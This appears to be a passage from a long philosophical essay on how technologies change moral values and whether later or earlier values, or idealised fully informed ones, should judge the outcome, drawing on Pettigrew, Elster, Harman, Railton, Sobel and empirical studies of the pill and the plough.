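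The committee's 1968 definition of death may have hidden a change in values. The committee altered only the definition, and people still believed that surgeons must not take vital organs from the living. But "dead" is partly a thick concept, because calling someone dead also settles how others may treat the body. Critics have complained that the committee drew the line where it would help transplant surgery. If they are right, people had changed how they weighed an unconscious patient's continued heartbeat against the life of someone who needed an organ. The test of explaining the facts to an earlier generation doesn't settle this case, because a doctor from 1940 could understand everything about the ventilator and still have no firm opinion about whether the patient was alive.

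Nickel and colleagues use the cases to criticize Swierstra's account. They argue that people can change their moral habits calmly, as someone does after moving from the country to the city, and that a technology can cause moral turmoil before it changes any habits. For example, a chip for selecting the traits of one's children might disturb people even if nobody ever used it. In their view, a technology is disruptive when it causes moral uncertainty, meaning that people no longer know which values or concepts apply. Car makers' software for cheating emissions tests caused outrage but little uncertainty, because nearly everyone knew what was wrong with it.

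This fits the three cases well, but they were chosen partly because good sources existed and other philosophers had already discussed them. All three concern medicine, and two concern reproduction. They therefore can't show how often technologies change values, and the paper accepts that the selection is narrow. It suggests that social media may work differently, by dividing people into groups that clash without trying to resolve their uncertainty together.

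### How fast attitudes to sex changed

*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* examines four historical cases of radical moral change and argues that scholars have not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions. Economists and sociologists have measured some of the changes involved but have had less success tracing their causes.

*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports that about 6% of American women in 1900 had had premarital sex by age 19, compared with about 75% a century later. Approval lagged behind behaviour. In 1968, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women had a permissive attitude to it. By 1983, the figures were 73% and 45%.

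In one economic model of why premarital sex lost its stigma, parents spend effort teaching their daughters to be ashamed of it, because a pregnancy would damage a daughter's prospects. As contraception improves, the teaching brings a smaller benefit, so parents do less of it and the stigma fades. Churches and governments also have less reason to teach shame. When economists ran the model with increasingly effective contraception, it produced a rise in premarital sex much like the real one. This shows that contraception could have had such an effect, but not that it did, because the model assumes that parents respond in this way. Over the same century, women also became better educated and took more paid jobs, and antibiotics made syphilis curable, so these changes may have contributed too.

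Comparing American states gives stronger evidence about cause, because they changed their laws at different times to let young unmarried women obtain the pill without a parent's consent. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used these differences in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) and concluded that earlier access led women to marry later and helped more of them enter professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers reexamined the period in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) and found that legal abortion did far more than the pill to delay marriage and motherhood, though she thought the pill had probably encouraged more sex among young women. Both studies measured what people did, so neither can establish how much the pill changed what they thought was right.

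The attitudes themselves could have shifted because individual women changed their minds or because younger women replaced older ones. A rough calculation suggests that at least some older women changed their minds. Women who became adults after 1968 made up about two fifths of adult American women by 1983. If 15% of the older three fifths were still permissive, they would contribute 0.6 × 15 = 9 percentage points to the total of 45. The younger women would have to contribute the other 36, so 36 ÷ 0.4 = 90% of them would have to be permissive, which seems too high.

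*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, 2020) investigated how common such changes of mind are, using General Social Survey data from Americans who were asked the same questions three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their opinions and keep the new ones, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If people have settled opinions and their answers just vary slightly from day to day, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, the answers fitted the second pattern better. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

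Four years is a short time to look for moral change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Philipp Lersch, 2023) used longer-running surveys from several countries and found more evidence that adults change, although modestly. Neither project tested the effect of a technology. But if most people form their values when young and then largely keep them, a technology will usually change a society's values over decades, as people who grew up with it replace those who didn't, and the officials who licensed it will often have retired by then.

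### The plough and the roles of women

Some effects of a technology on values may outlast the technology. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that differences in gender roles go back partly to farming tools. Pulling or guiding a plough takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after children. Where farmers used ploughs, men therefore did most of the work in the fields and women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural.

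In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested whether plough farming affected later views of women's roles. They used records of traditional farming methods for more than 1,200 ethnic groups to estimate what share of each modern country's population descends from plough users. Where that share was higher, a smaller proportion of women did paid work. The estimated difference between countries where everyone had plough-using ancestors and countries where no one did was more than ten percentage points. People in countries with a higher share were also more likely to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce and that men make better political leaders.

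Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough, which would reverse cause and effect. To deal with this, the economists looked at which crops each place's soil and climate suited. Wheat and barley benefit from ploughing much more than root crops or millet do, so this partly determines whether farmers plough. Places suited to wheat and barley showed the same pattern. So did the children of immigrants in the United States and Europe, who lived under the same laws as their neighbours but differed according to where their parents came from. This suggests that families passed on the beliefs themselves.

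Of the measurements discussed here, this is the best evidence that a technology changed values, but land that suits wheat may also have influenced gender roles in other ways, such as through trade or the wealth of early states. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warns that studies linking distant history to modern outcomes often look more precise than they are, because neighbouring countries resemble each other and so aren't fully independent cases.

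Even if the effect is real, the values it shaped could still change. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about 34% in 1950 to 60% by the end of the century, in a country where most people descended from plough users. That increase is larger than the difference the economists associate with the plough. A legislator in an early farming society who foresaw the effect on women would have needed to know which century's attitudes to judge it by.

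### Underestimating one's own change

An evaluator may assume that her present values will last. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the past ten. In one experiment, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier.

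This is only indirect evidence that anyone's forecast was wrong, because the researchers compared different people instead of questioning the same ones again ten years later. The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers checked the reports of personality change against a survey that had followed the same people for about a decade, and found changes of similar size, but they had no such check for values.

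Reasonable uncertainty may also explain part of the apparent illusion. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5, and in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If she has to predict a single number, 5 is the best guess. It makes her look as if she expects no change, even if she knows her rating will move by one point but not in which direction. The study concerns the ordinary changes of adult life, so it can't show how well people would foresee the effect of a new technology. They would probably do worse, since they can watch their elders grow older but have never watched anyone live with the technology.

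### Techno-moral scenarios

Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink propose writing scenarios to help people imagine how their moral standards might change. The writer first describes present moral beliefs and how past controversies shaped them. She then introduces the technology and works out what people would say for and against it. To do this, she uses a catalogue of arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears, for example that nobody can stop progress or that God doesn't want us to interfere. Finally, she judges which arguments would probably prevail. The resulting beliefs are the starting point for the next round, in which the technology has spread further and people judge it by different standards.

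They illustrated the method with an imaginary pill against obesity. Someone writing a scenario about such a pill might ask whether people would blame the obese more once staying fat looked like a choice, or less because a drug had worked where willpower failed. An ordinary forecast of the pill's sales and side effects would leave this question out. On a related subject, Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) tried to anticipate how genomics, the study of all of an organism's genes, might change moral and political debate.

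Van de Poel suggests using scenarios when it is impossible to predict future values. Kudina and Verbeek think scenarios are too speculative to be reliable, so they prefer to study how people respond to a technology that already exists. Their method produces better evidence, but it can't start until there is at least a prototype for people to discuss. In the three medical cases, Nickel and colleagues found that the record of moral uncertainty began well after the technology was first developed and introduced, sometimes several years later, so researchers who watch only the early discussion may miss it.

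Scenarios could work without coming true, because their inventors mainly want them to improve public discussion. Researchers could test whether they do by randomly assigning people to read either a scenario or plain facts about a technology, then comparing how many later disputes each group foresaw. They could also score old scenarios, as Albright did with the forecasts in *The Year 2000*. Nobody seems to have done either on a useful scale.

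The obesity pill would be a good first case to study. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss as an injection in 2021 and as a pill in December 2025, so researchers can compare the 2009 scenario with what people now say about weight, effort and blame. They would need survey questions that pollsters were already asking before 2021. They would also have to separate the drug's influence from that of campaigns against weight stigma, which had begun to change attitudes before most people had heard of the drug.

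## Whether earlier or later values should decide

Suppose a scenario writer got everything right, and a government learned both how people would use the sleep drug and what they would come to think of it. Their later values would then be part of the known outcome, like their working hours. The government would still have to choose whether to judge the outcome by those values or by its own, and it could not settle that by learning more about the future.

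Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the best-known illustration. In its World State, technicians grow embryos in bottles and stunt many of them so they will be content with dull work. Children hear slogans in their sleep, adults take a pleasant drug called soma, and nobody has parents or a spouse. There is no war, and nearly everyone is happy. Most readers disapprove of this society even though its inhabitants approve of it.

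Readers of *Brave New World* and the citizens it describes don't disagree about how the society works. In the opening chapter, students tour the hatchery and learn how technicians produced them. Most citizens know little history or literature, which may be why they don't object, but Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, has read the banned books and still approves. He admits that the World State has sacrificed art, science and religion, but thinks stability and happiness were worth it. John, who grew up outside the World State, replies by claiming the right to be unhappy.

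Huxley wrote *Brave New World* to repel readers, so their horror is weak evidence that the World State is bad. A reader who still rejects it after calm reflection can say that the inhabitants approve of it only because they were conditioned to. But they could answer that she values families and Shakespeare only because she was raised to, so she needs some further reason to trust her values over theirs.

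### Choosing one set of values or requiring both

The simplest rule is to judge by the values people hold now. People think their current values are right, and expecting to change their minds is not in itself a reason to do so. A pacifist has no reason to take a pill that would make him love violence just because he would be pleased with the results afterwards. But earlier generations could have defended their own values in the same way. Hopster (2022) notes in *Future value change* that birth outside marriage was a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and has arguably lost all moral significance there. Someone in 1900 who judged today's England by her own values would have considered this change a loss, and few people now would defer to her.

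We could instead judge by later values, since the people who hold them will have to live with the outcome. A forty-year-old who plans her pension without considering what she will want at eighty seems to be making a mistake. Derek Parfit thought this was hard to explain if all reasons are based on a person's desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions.

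Under this rule, a government could make almost any outcome good by conditioning people to like it. The rule may also give no single answer, because the later values depend on the decision. Whether the government legalizes or bans the sleep drug, people may later be glad that it did.

A more cautious rule is to approve only what both the earlier and the later values approve. No generation could then complain that another had overruled it. We could accept painless dentistry and reject the World State. But this rule also blocks any change that only the later values would favour, including many changes that people now regard as progress.

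Letting later values decide can leave no acceptable option. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

### Averaging the two

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and to average their values:

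V(o) = Σₜ wₜ × Uₜ(o)

Uₜ(o) is how good outcome *o* is by the values she holds at time *t*, and wₜ is the weight those values get. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Present values get a weight of 1 if only they count, and 0 if only later values count.

Suppose the government values outcome B, in which work expands to fill the night, at −5, and a generation raised on the sleep drug would value it at +4. With equal weights, B is worth:

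(0.5 × −5) + (0.5 × 4) = −2.5 + 2 = −0.5

If later values have weight *w*, the sum is (1 − *w*) × −5 + *w* × 4, or 9*w* − 5. B therefore counts as good only if later values get more than 5/9 of the weight, about 56%.

A smaller weight can change the decision about the drug. Suppose outcome A, in which people spend the nights on leisure, is worth +10 by both sets of values but has a probability of only 0.2. By present values alone, allowing the drug has an expected value of (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × −5) = −2. If present and later values get equal weight, the expected value is 2 + (0.8 × −0.5) = +1.6. The decision changes from no to yes once later values get more than 5/18 of the weight, or about 28%.

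Pettigrew averages only the values and uses the person's present probability estimates. If she were deciding for a group, its members could object to her using only her own values, because they want different things, but not to her using her own well-informed estimates, because everyone wants their beliefs to be true. If he is right, this difference counts against the asymmetry claim. A forecaster can treat other people's beliefs as evidence and arrive at one estimate, but an evaluator who has done the same still has to choose how to weight the values.

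The average also makes sense only if the −5 and the +4 are on the same scale. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare the strength of one person's values at different times, let alone the values of two generations. If people raised on the drug expressed themselves more enthusiastically, their +4 might be equivalent to no more than our +2. With equal weights, B would then be worth −1.5.

Another weakness is that the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Being her parent is worth 2 to him, now and at every later time, and not adopting her is worth 1, so he should adopt. But Sophie could be an introvert or an extrovert. He knows that he will come to prefer whichever he thinks more likely and strongly dislike the thought of the other. He will sometimes be wrong about her, and at those times his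 values will count against being the parent of the child he has. If he evaluates the two possibilities separately and weights each time equally, adopting is worth 0, so he should not adopt.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe each outcome so fully that no further detail would matter to any past, present or future self. To describe the sleep drug's outcomes this fully, a government would have to know everything that later generations will care about, so a better evaluation would again require more prediction.

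### What could justify the weights

Giving equal weight to past, present and future values can favour changing oneself over improving the world. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society can either campaign against the oppression or learn to like it. If she campaigns, her past, present and future selves all value the improved society at 4. If she adapts, her past and present selves value the unchanged society at 2, but her future self values it at 9. The averages are 4 for campaigning and (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3 = 4.3 for adapting. Equal weighting therefore implies that she should adapt, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

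She could give impermissible values no weight, but she would first need a standard for deciding which values are impermissible. This would also leave milder cases unresolved, such as a person who replaces her ambitions with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are closer to the present one, for example because they share its values or memories. He takes this idea from Parfit, who described a young socialist nobleman in Russia who is about to inherit large estates. The nobleman signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later, he does ask. Parfit thought she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense not the person to whom she made the promise.

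Under this approach, much depends on how much a person discounts her future self. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between two careers. She now values being a conservation officer at 6 and being a police officer at 2, but doing police work would lead her to value it at 18. She should join the police only if she gives that later self a weight above (6 − 2) ÷ (18 − 2) = 1/4. Pettigrew thinks rationality places hardly any limits on such weights, and he suggests considering closeness but doesn't require it. If he is right, two officials could agree on every fact about outcome B, give later values weights of 0.5 and 0.6, and reach opposite verdicts without either being irrational.

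His theory is about individuals, and closeness is a less convincing guide for societies. The more a technology changed people's values, the less their opinion of it would count. This would help stop a government from excusing a World State, but a slave-owning society using the same rule would have given very little weight to the views of its abolitionist descendants.

We could instead give equal weight to everyone who lives with the outcome. If one generation makes the decision and ten equally large generations grow up with the drug, later values get a weight of 10/11 and B is worth (−5 + 40) ÷ 11, or about +3.2. This seems fairer to the people affected, but any arrangement that lasts long enough and keeps its members content, such as the World State, would score very well.

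The weights could also reflect how likely each set of values is to be right. That makes sense only if values can be right or wrong, for example because some things are good whatever anyone's attitudes, or because right values are those people would reach with full information and sound reflection. The important question is then whether people's later approval is good evidence that they are right.

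### Approval that proves little

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference is adaptive because he has adjusted what he wants to what he can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and thought adaptive preferences are a poor guide to what is good for people. If people come to despise rest because their employers never let them have any, their contempt is little evidence of the value of rest.

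Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a poor region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested. Some of this change was probably in what they knew about health, not in their values, but their earlier lack of complaint clearly did not show that they were living well.

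Nussbaum therefore proposed judging societies by what people are able to do and be, using a list that includes bodily health and play. By that standard, outcome B might be bad even if the people in it were content. But the list needs its own defence, and its supporters could too easily dismiss anyone who disagrees as having adapted.

Adaptation can distort earlier values too. Elster asked whether the Industrial Revolution could have been good even if it made people's wants grow faster than their incomes and so left them more frustrated. If peasants had been content partly because they had no alternative, their contentment was weak evidence that their lives were better. Similarly, people today may cherish sleep partly because nobody can do without it.

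Later approval may also be less common than it looks. Van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022) describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance. People may follow a norm they dislike because each believes that everyone else approves of it and would punish them for breaking it. In survey data that Bicchieri cites on female genital cutting, the practice was more common than support for it in most of the countries surveyed. Workers in the sleepless society could likewise all praise the night shift in public while privately disliking it.

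### Being glad it happened

Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that even sincere, reasonable approval can be poor evidence. In one of her examples, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that if she has one, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks this gladness would be reasonable, but that the girl should still wait until she is older.

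The girl might defend having the baby now by a general principle. If people reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be worse informed or worse judges by then, they should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. Harman argues that the principle fails for preferences because whom we love changes. The later preference is reasonable because the mother loves a particular child, and at fourteen she has no such child to love.

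Harman accepts some arguments of this kind. If she expects to be glad tomorrow that she worked on her paper instead of going to a film, that is a good reason to think she should work, because she will be glad precisely because working was better. Expected gladness no longer supports such a conclusion when it would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

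Measuring how strongly people later approve doesn't solve the problem, because a high figure may partly reflect attachment. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Mary would be mildly glad if she prudently decided against having another child, but intensely glad if she had the child, because love stirs more passion than prudence does.

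Harman's argument is highly relevant to technologies that have lasted a generation. People raised in the sleepless society would have met their friends and partners there, and many of them would not otherwise exist. They could reasonably be glad that the drug was allowed, even if allowing it was a mistake. We should give more weight to their approval if it rests on something besides attachment, as when patients welcome an anaesthetic because it spares them pain.

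Pettigrew objects to all reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it", because it uses later values to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. He thinks we should judge each outcome by the values we would have in it, while also counting our present values. In one example, a diner chooses between two menus, each consisting of a pill and a dessert. The first pill would make her love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, and it comes with the sorbet. The second would make her hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and it comes with the ice cream. She would wish she had the ice cream if she chose the first menu, and be glad she didn't have the sorbet if she chose the second, yet the first is obviously the better choice.

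The example is convincing for desserts, which are good for someone mostly because she likes them. Harman treats approval as evidence that a choice was right, whereas Pettigrew thinks later values help determine what is right. Anyone who thinks the World State would be bad however much its citizens loved it needs something closer to Harman's approach.

### Telling learning from adaptation

Later approval is better evidence when people reached it by learning. Someone may stop condemning homosexuality after getting to know gay couples and finding that their relationships are much like her own. Hopster treats moral change as partly a way societies learn, because norms often develop in response to the problems of living together. This gives us some reason to respect the values of people who have dealt with a technology for decades. But a norm can solve a problem for some members of a society at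 the expense of others, as when norms that supported slavery helped landowners get labour from the people they enslaved. Van de Poel largely separates explaining why values changed from judging whether the change was progress.

One test is whether people would endorse the way their values changed if they knew about it. The philosopher John Christman proposed a similar condition for autonomy, under which a desire is a person's own only if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to it. If the sleepless learned that an employers' advertising campaign had taught them to despise rest, many might start to doubt that contempt.

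Asking people afterwards whether they endorse the process that changed their values fails for the World State in *Brave New World*, which could teach children in their sleep to approve of being taught that way. We could ask people before the process changes them, but they would reject some good processes too. A devout father may refuse to send his son to a university where he expects sound arguments to weaken the boy's faith. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy, so little theory exists to help with such cases.

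Elster proposed a different test, which is to restore the missing option. If the fox wants the grapes again once he can reach them, he had only adapted to not having them, whereas someone who has learned that she dislikes grapes will still refuse them. A government could offer the sleepless a year of ordinary nights on full pay. If most of them took it and asked for more, their earlier contempt for rest would look adaptive. If they refused, it might still be adaptive, because people can keep such a preference out of habit long after the reason for it has gone. The test is also impossible if the technology is irreversible. The World State, for example, could not give its adults a childhood with parents.

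Whether people were free to disagree also matters. The World State in *Brave New World* sends its dissenters to remote islands, so a lack of complaints there proves little. Approval means more in a society with a free press and anonymous surveys, where critics of the night shift can find each other. But open debate helps only if people are still capable of objecting, and thoroughly conditioned people would not object even without censorship.

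All these tests can expose crude manipulation, but they are least useful when a change is deep enough to also alter how people judge the process, restore old options or conduct a debate.

### Whether to change anything now

If present values will probably change, people might have reason to revise their norms now. Danaher and Hopster, in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), identify eight possible responses to the prospect of moral revolutions but don't endorse any. The responses vary with how certain the change is, whether they concern what to believe or what to do, and which ethical and metaethical views they assume. For example, someone who thinks later generations will probably know more about morality could hold her present views less confidently, while someone who expects later values to be worse could try to prevent the change. The prediction that values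 will change doesn't by itself support either response.

When nobody can say how likely each change is, Hopster suggests that those who study future values concentrate on identifying especially harmful changes that are realistically possible, as climate scientists often do. A change counts as realistic if there is some reason to think it could happen, such as a historical precedent or a plausible mechanism, and not merely because we can't rule it out. A government could then look out for a sleepless society that abandoned workers who fell ill, even if it hadn't settled the weights for everything else. But it would still be using present values to decide which changes are harmful.

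Robin Hanson thinks people usually know what they want, but he is alarmed by how their wants have changed. People can try a new tool locally and drop it if it doesn't work. Norms are harder to test because whole communities share them, so the real test is whether those communities grow or decline. Hanson argues that values have changed much faster in the last few centuries, largely because activists campaigned for the changes, and he doubts that competition between activists selects values that help a culture survive. He fears that cultures have long been drifting in a harmful direction, and thinks people should welcome a change only after checking that it makes them better off.

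This is a good reason not to assume that later values are wiser, but it doesn't show that earlier ones are right, because a culture can survive with terrible values. The World State, for example, is built to last, so it would not obviously fail Hanson's test. His warning also raises a problem for futarchy. Leaving values to its slower, less expert democratic half makes more sense if values change slowly. If they are changing quickly and nobody is checking them, the representatives who define welfare have a much harder job.

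Bernard Williams doubted that judging between such different outlooks always has a point. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he distinguished real confrontations between ways of life from notional ones. A confrontation is real if people could actually adopt the other way of life without losing their grip on reality. Our confrontation with the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai is notional, because nobody today could live that way. Williams thought we can understand such lives, but that calling them right or wrong has little point. He called this view the "relativism of distance", and allowed that judgments about justice might be an exception.

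If some future societies are as distant from us as the samurai, perhaps including one that has not slept for ten thousand years, the asymmetry claim would be misguided in their case, because no evaluation of them, easy or hard, would be useful. But the comparison with the samurai is incomplete, because we cannot affect whether the samurai existed, while a government that allows the sleep drug helps to bring the distant society about. The first people to live with the drug will also be that government's own citizens.

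## Whether full information and reflection would settle the judgment

A government that can't choose between its own values and those of later generations could appeal to idealised values, the ones people would hold with full information and sound reflection. If these values determine what is good, anyone who knew everything about an outcome and used that knowledge properly would know how good it was. This is the strongest philosophical form of the asymmetry claim because, unlike Hanson's appeal to everyday decisions, it gives a reason for evaluations to follow from the facts.

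### From experienced judges to an ideal adviser

John Stuart Mill proposed a simple version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought that such judges would rank the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body, and that a fool might disagree because he has experienced only the pleasures of the body.

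Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed intellectual pleasures later give them up. He replied that these people have lost the capacity to enjoy them, which is easily lost without use. This protects his ranking but weakens his test, because someone who has experienced both pleasures may no longer be able to appreciate one of them. A critic could equally say that elderly scholars have lost the capacity for bodily pleasure. Memory can also be unreliable, as the former colostomy patients showed.

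Later philosophers replaced Mill's real judges with an imaginary, better-informed version of the person whose good is in question. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces this idea from Mill through Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt to Peter Railton. Sidgwick considered defining the good as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get it. Brandt called a desire rational if it survives cognitive psychotherapy, his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him in childhood might lose the aversion by dwelling on how few dogs bite.

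*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains why Railton's version is more complicated. The simplest view is that whatever I desire is good for me, but I may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. A second view is that my good is what I would desire if I had all the information, could understand it, and had experienced every life open to me. But that better-informed version of me may have tastes that don't suit me as I am. If I am an uneducated labourer and my better-informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, his wish to spend the evening on a hard mathematical problem has little to do with what would be good for me.

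Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want for the actual one. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation under these conditions:

1. He is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances".
2. He makes no cognitive errors.
3. He makes no mistakes in instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to achieve his aims.

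Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water, so water is good for him.

Technologies affect many people, so Railton's similar account of moral rightness is also relevant. He holds that what is morally right is what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. On this view, there is a correct evaluation of the sleepless society, and both the government that licensed the drug and the people who live with it might be wrong about it.

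Even if Railton is right, complete knowledge might settle the question for an ideal adviser but be of little help to anyone else. An official would have to predict what fully informed people would want, and Sobel notes a common complaint that nobody could know much about what such highly idealised beings would want.

### Whether one adviser could appreciate every life

Some philosophers think that the ideal adviser is impossible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable", and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises closely related objections. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

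1. To rank the lives open to a person, the adviser must know what each would be like for her.
2. Nobody can know this about some lives without living them, or at least having the feelings and tastes of someone who does.
3. Some of these feelings and tastes exclude each other, and living one life can destroy the capacity to appreciate another.
4. To rank the lives, the adviser must appreciate all of them from a single viewpoint.
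5. So there are some lives that no adviser could rank.

The second premise resembles Paul's claim about transformative experience. The third is that even living every life might not be enough. In Sobel's example, an adviser who had already experienced many possible first kisses could not experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

Rosati's examples involve a person's whole character, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing to eat liquorice ice cream, which leaves a person's existing tastes unchanged. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is deciding which feelings to develop and which to suppress. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base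 a preference.

*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, describes two ways an adviser might gain the necessary experience. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the order would matter. If she tried the sleepless life after years of sleeping, she would miss dreams and bedtime in a way that people born into the sleepless society never could. Or she could forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each one more as the people who live it do, but she might value the same life differently at different times, and she would need a further viewpoint to decide between those judgments.

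Sobel also suggests that the adviser might go mad, or find our lives so pathetic that she wished us dead. His underlying point, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the human limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to difficult problems, not that the adviser is impossible. Other critics reject particular premises. According to Gwern's summary, Anton Tupa denies the second premise because he thinks an adviser could assess a person's life without adopting that person's viewpoint. Gerald Beaulieu argues that an adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate conflicting viewpoints.

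A reader of Gwern's summary replied more bluntly. Suppose Alice and Bob each live for one day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. The reader argued that anybody can tell whose life is better, so it must be possible to judge lives. Another reader answered that being able to judge an easy case doesn't mean being able to judge them all, just as someone can see that one simple computer program will stop without having a method that works for every program. Both readers are right. A government could judge CFCs without an adviser who had lived many lives, but the sleepless society is closer to Rosati's examples than to the case of Alice and Bob.

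### Why the informed self should have authority

Suppose the adviser is possible after all. A person could still ask why she should care what the adviser wants. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases in which learning more clearly improves what people want. A thirsty man loses his desire to drink from a glass when he learns that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that he is the defence lawyer. The difficulty is in extending this authority to everything a fully informed self would want:

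1. New information deserves to change a person's wants when it corrects a mistake, as it does with the poison.
2. Full information would also change her wants in ways that don't correct any mistake.
3. So the fact that her fully informed self wants something doesn't by itself give her a reason to want it.

An example from Allan Gibbard supports the second premise. Someone who vividly realised what was going on inside other people's bodies as they ate might be too disgusted to dine with them. That person would be better informed, but would hardly have discovered that dining with friends is bad. Shemmer imagines a person whose informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The actual person could reasonably decline to follow.

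Rosati's version of the problem concerns empathy. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, her adviser has to feel what the friends feel, and so may want her to be kinder. If the tactless person has little empathy, her adviser's wish may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want one. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the tactless person wishes she were kinder, she has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser, but this reply fails if she has no such wish.

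Shemmer finds a further gap in Railton's account. The adviser has to decide what to want for somebody with different tastes, and the theory gives him no standard for deciding. Suppose he wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We should conclude that he perversely wants his actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for his actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person is one who wants to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to define.

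David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why a theory that bases value on people's wants should correct those wants. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good, it is unclear why anyone should prefer informed wants to uninformed ones.

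Sobel answers that a person who wants something because of a false picture of it doesn't, in an important sense, want the thing as it really is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might clean her palate between flavours so that she gets an accurate impression of each. We can do this without having decided which she ought to prefer. Enoch defended his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

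Sobel's answer gives a good reason to correct false pictures of an outcome. If a citizen wants the sleep drug because she imagines long, quiet nights with a book, but the nights would be full of work, she wants something other than the society she would get. But his answer gives no reason to make the adviser calmer, kinder or more consistent than the citizen is, and many people want those improvements in an idealised self too.

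### Asking less of the adviser

These theories could survive most of the objections by requiring less of the adviser. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the person's options. A theory might require the adviser to know only as much as the actual person could know. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and that David Lewis asked for accurate imagination but not complete knowledge.

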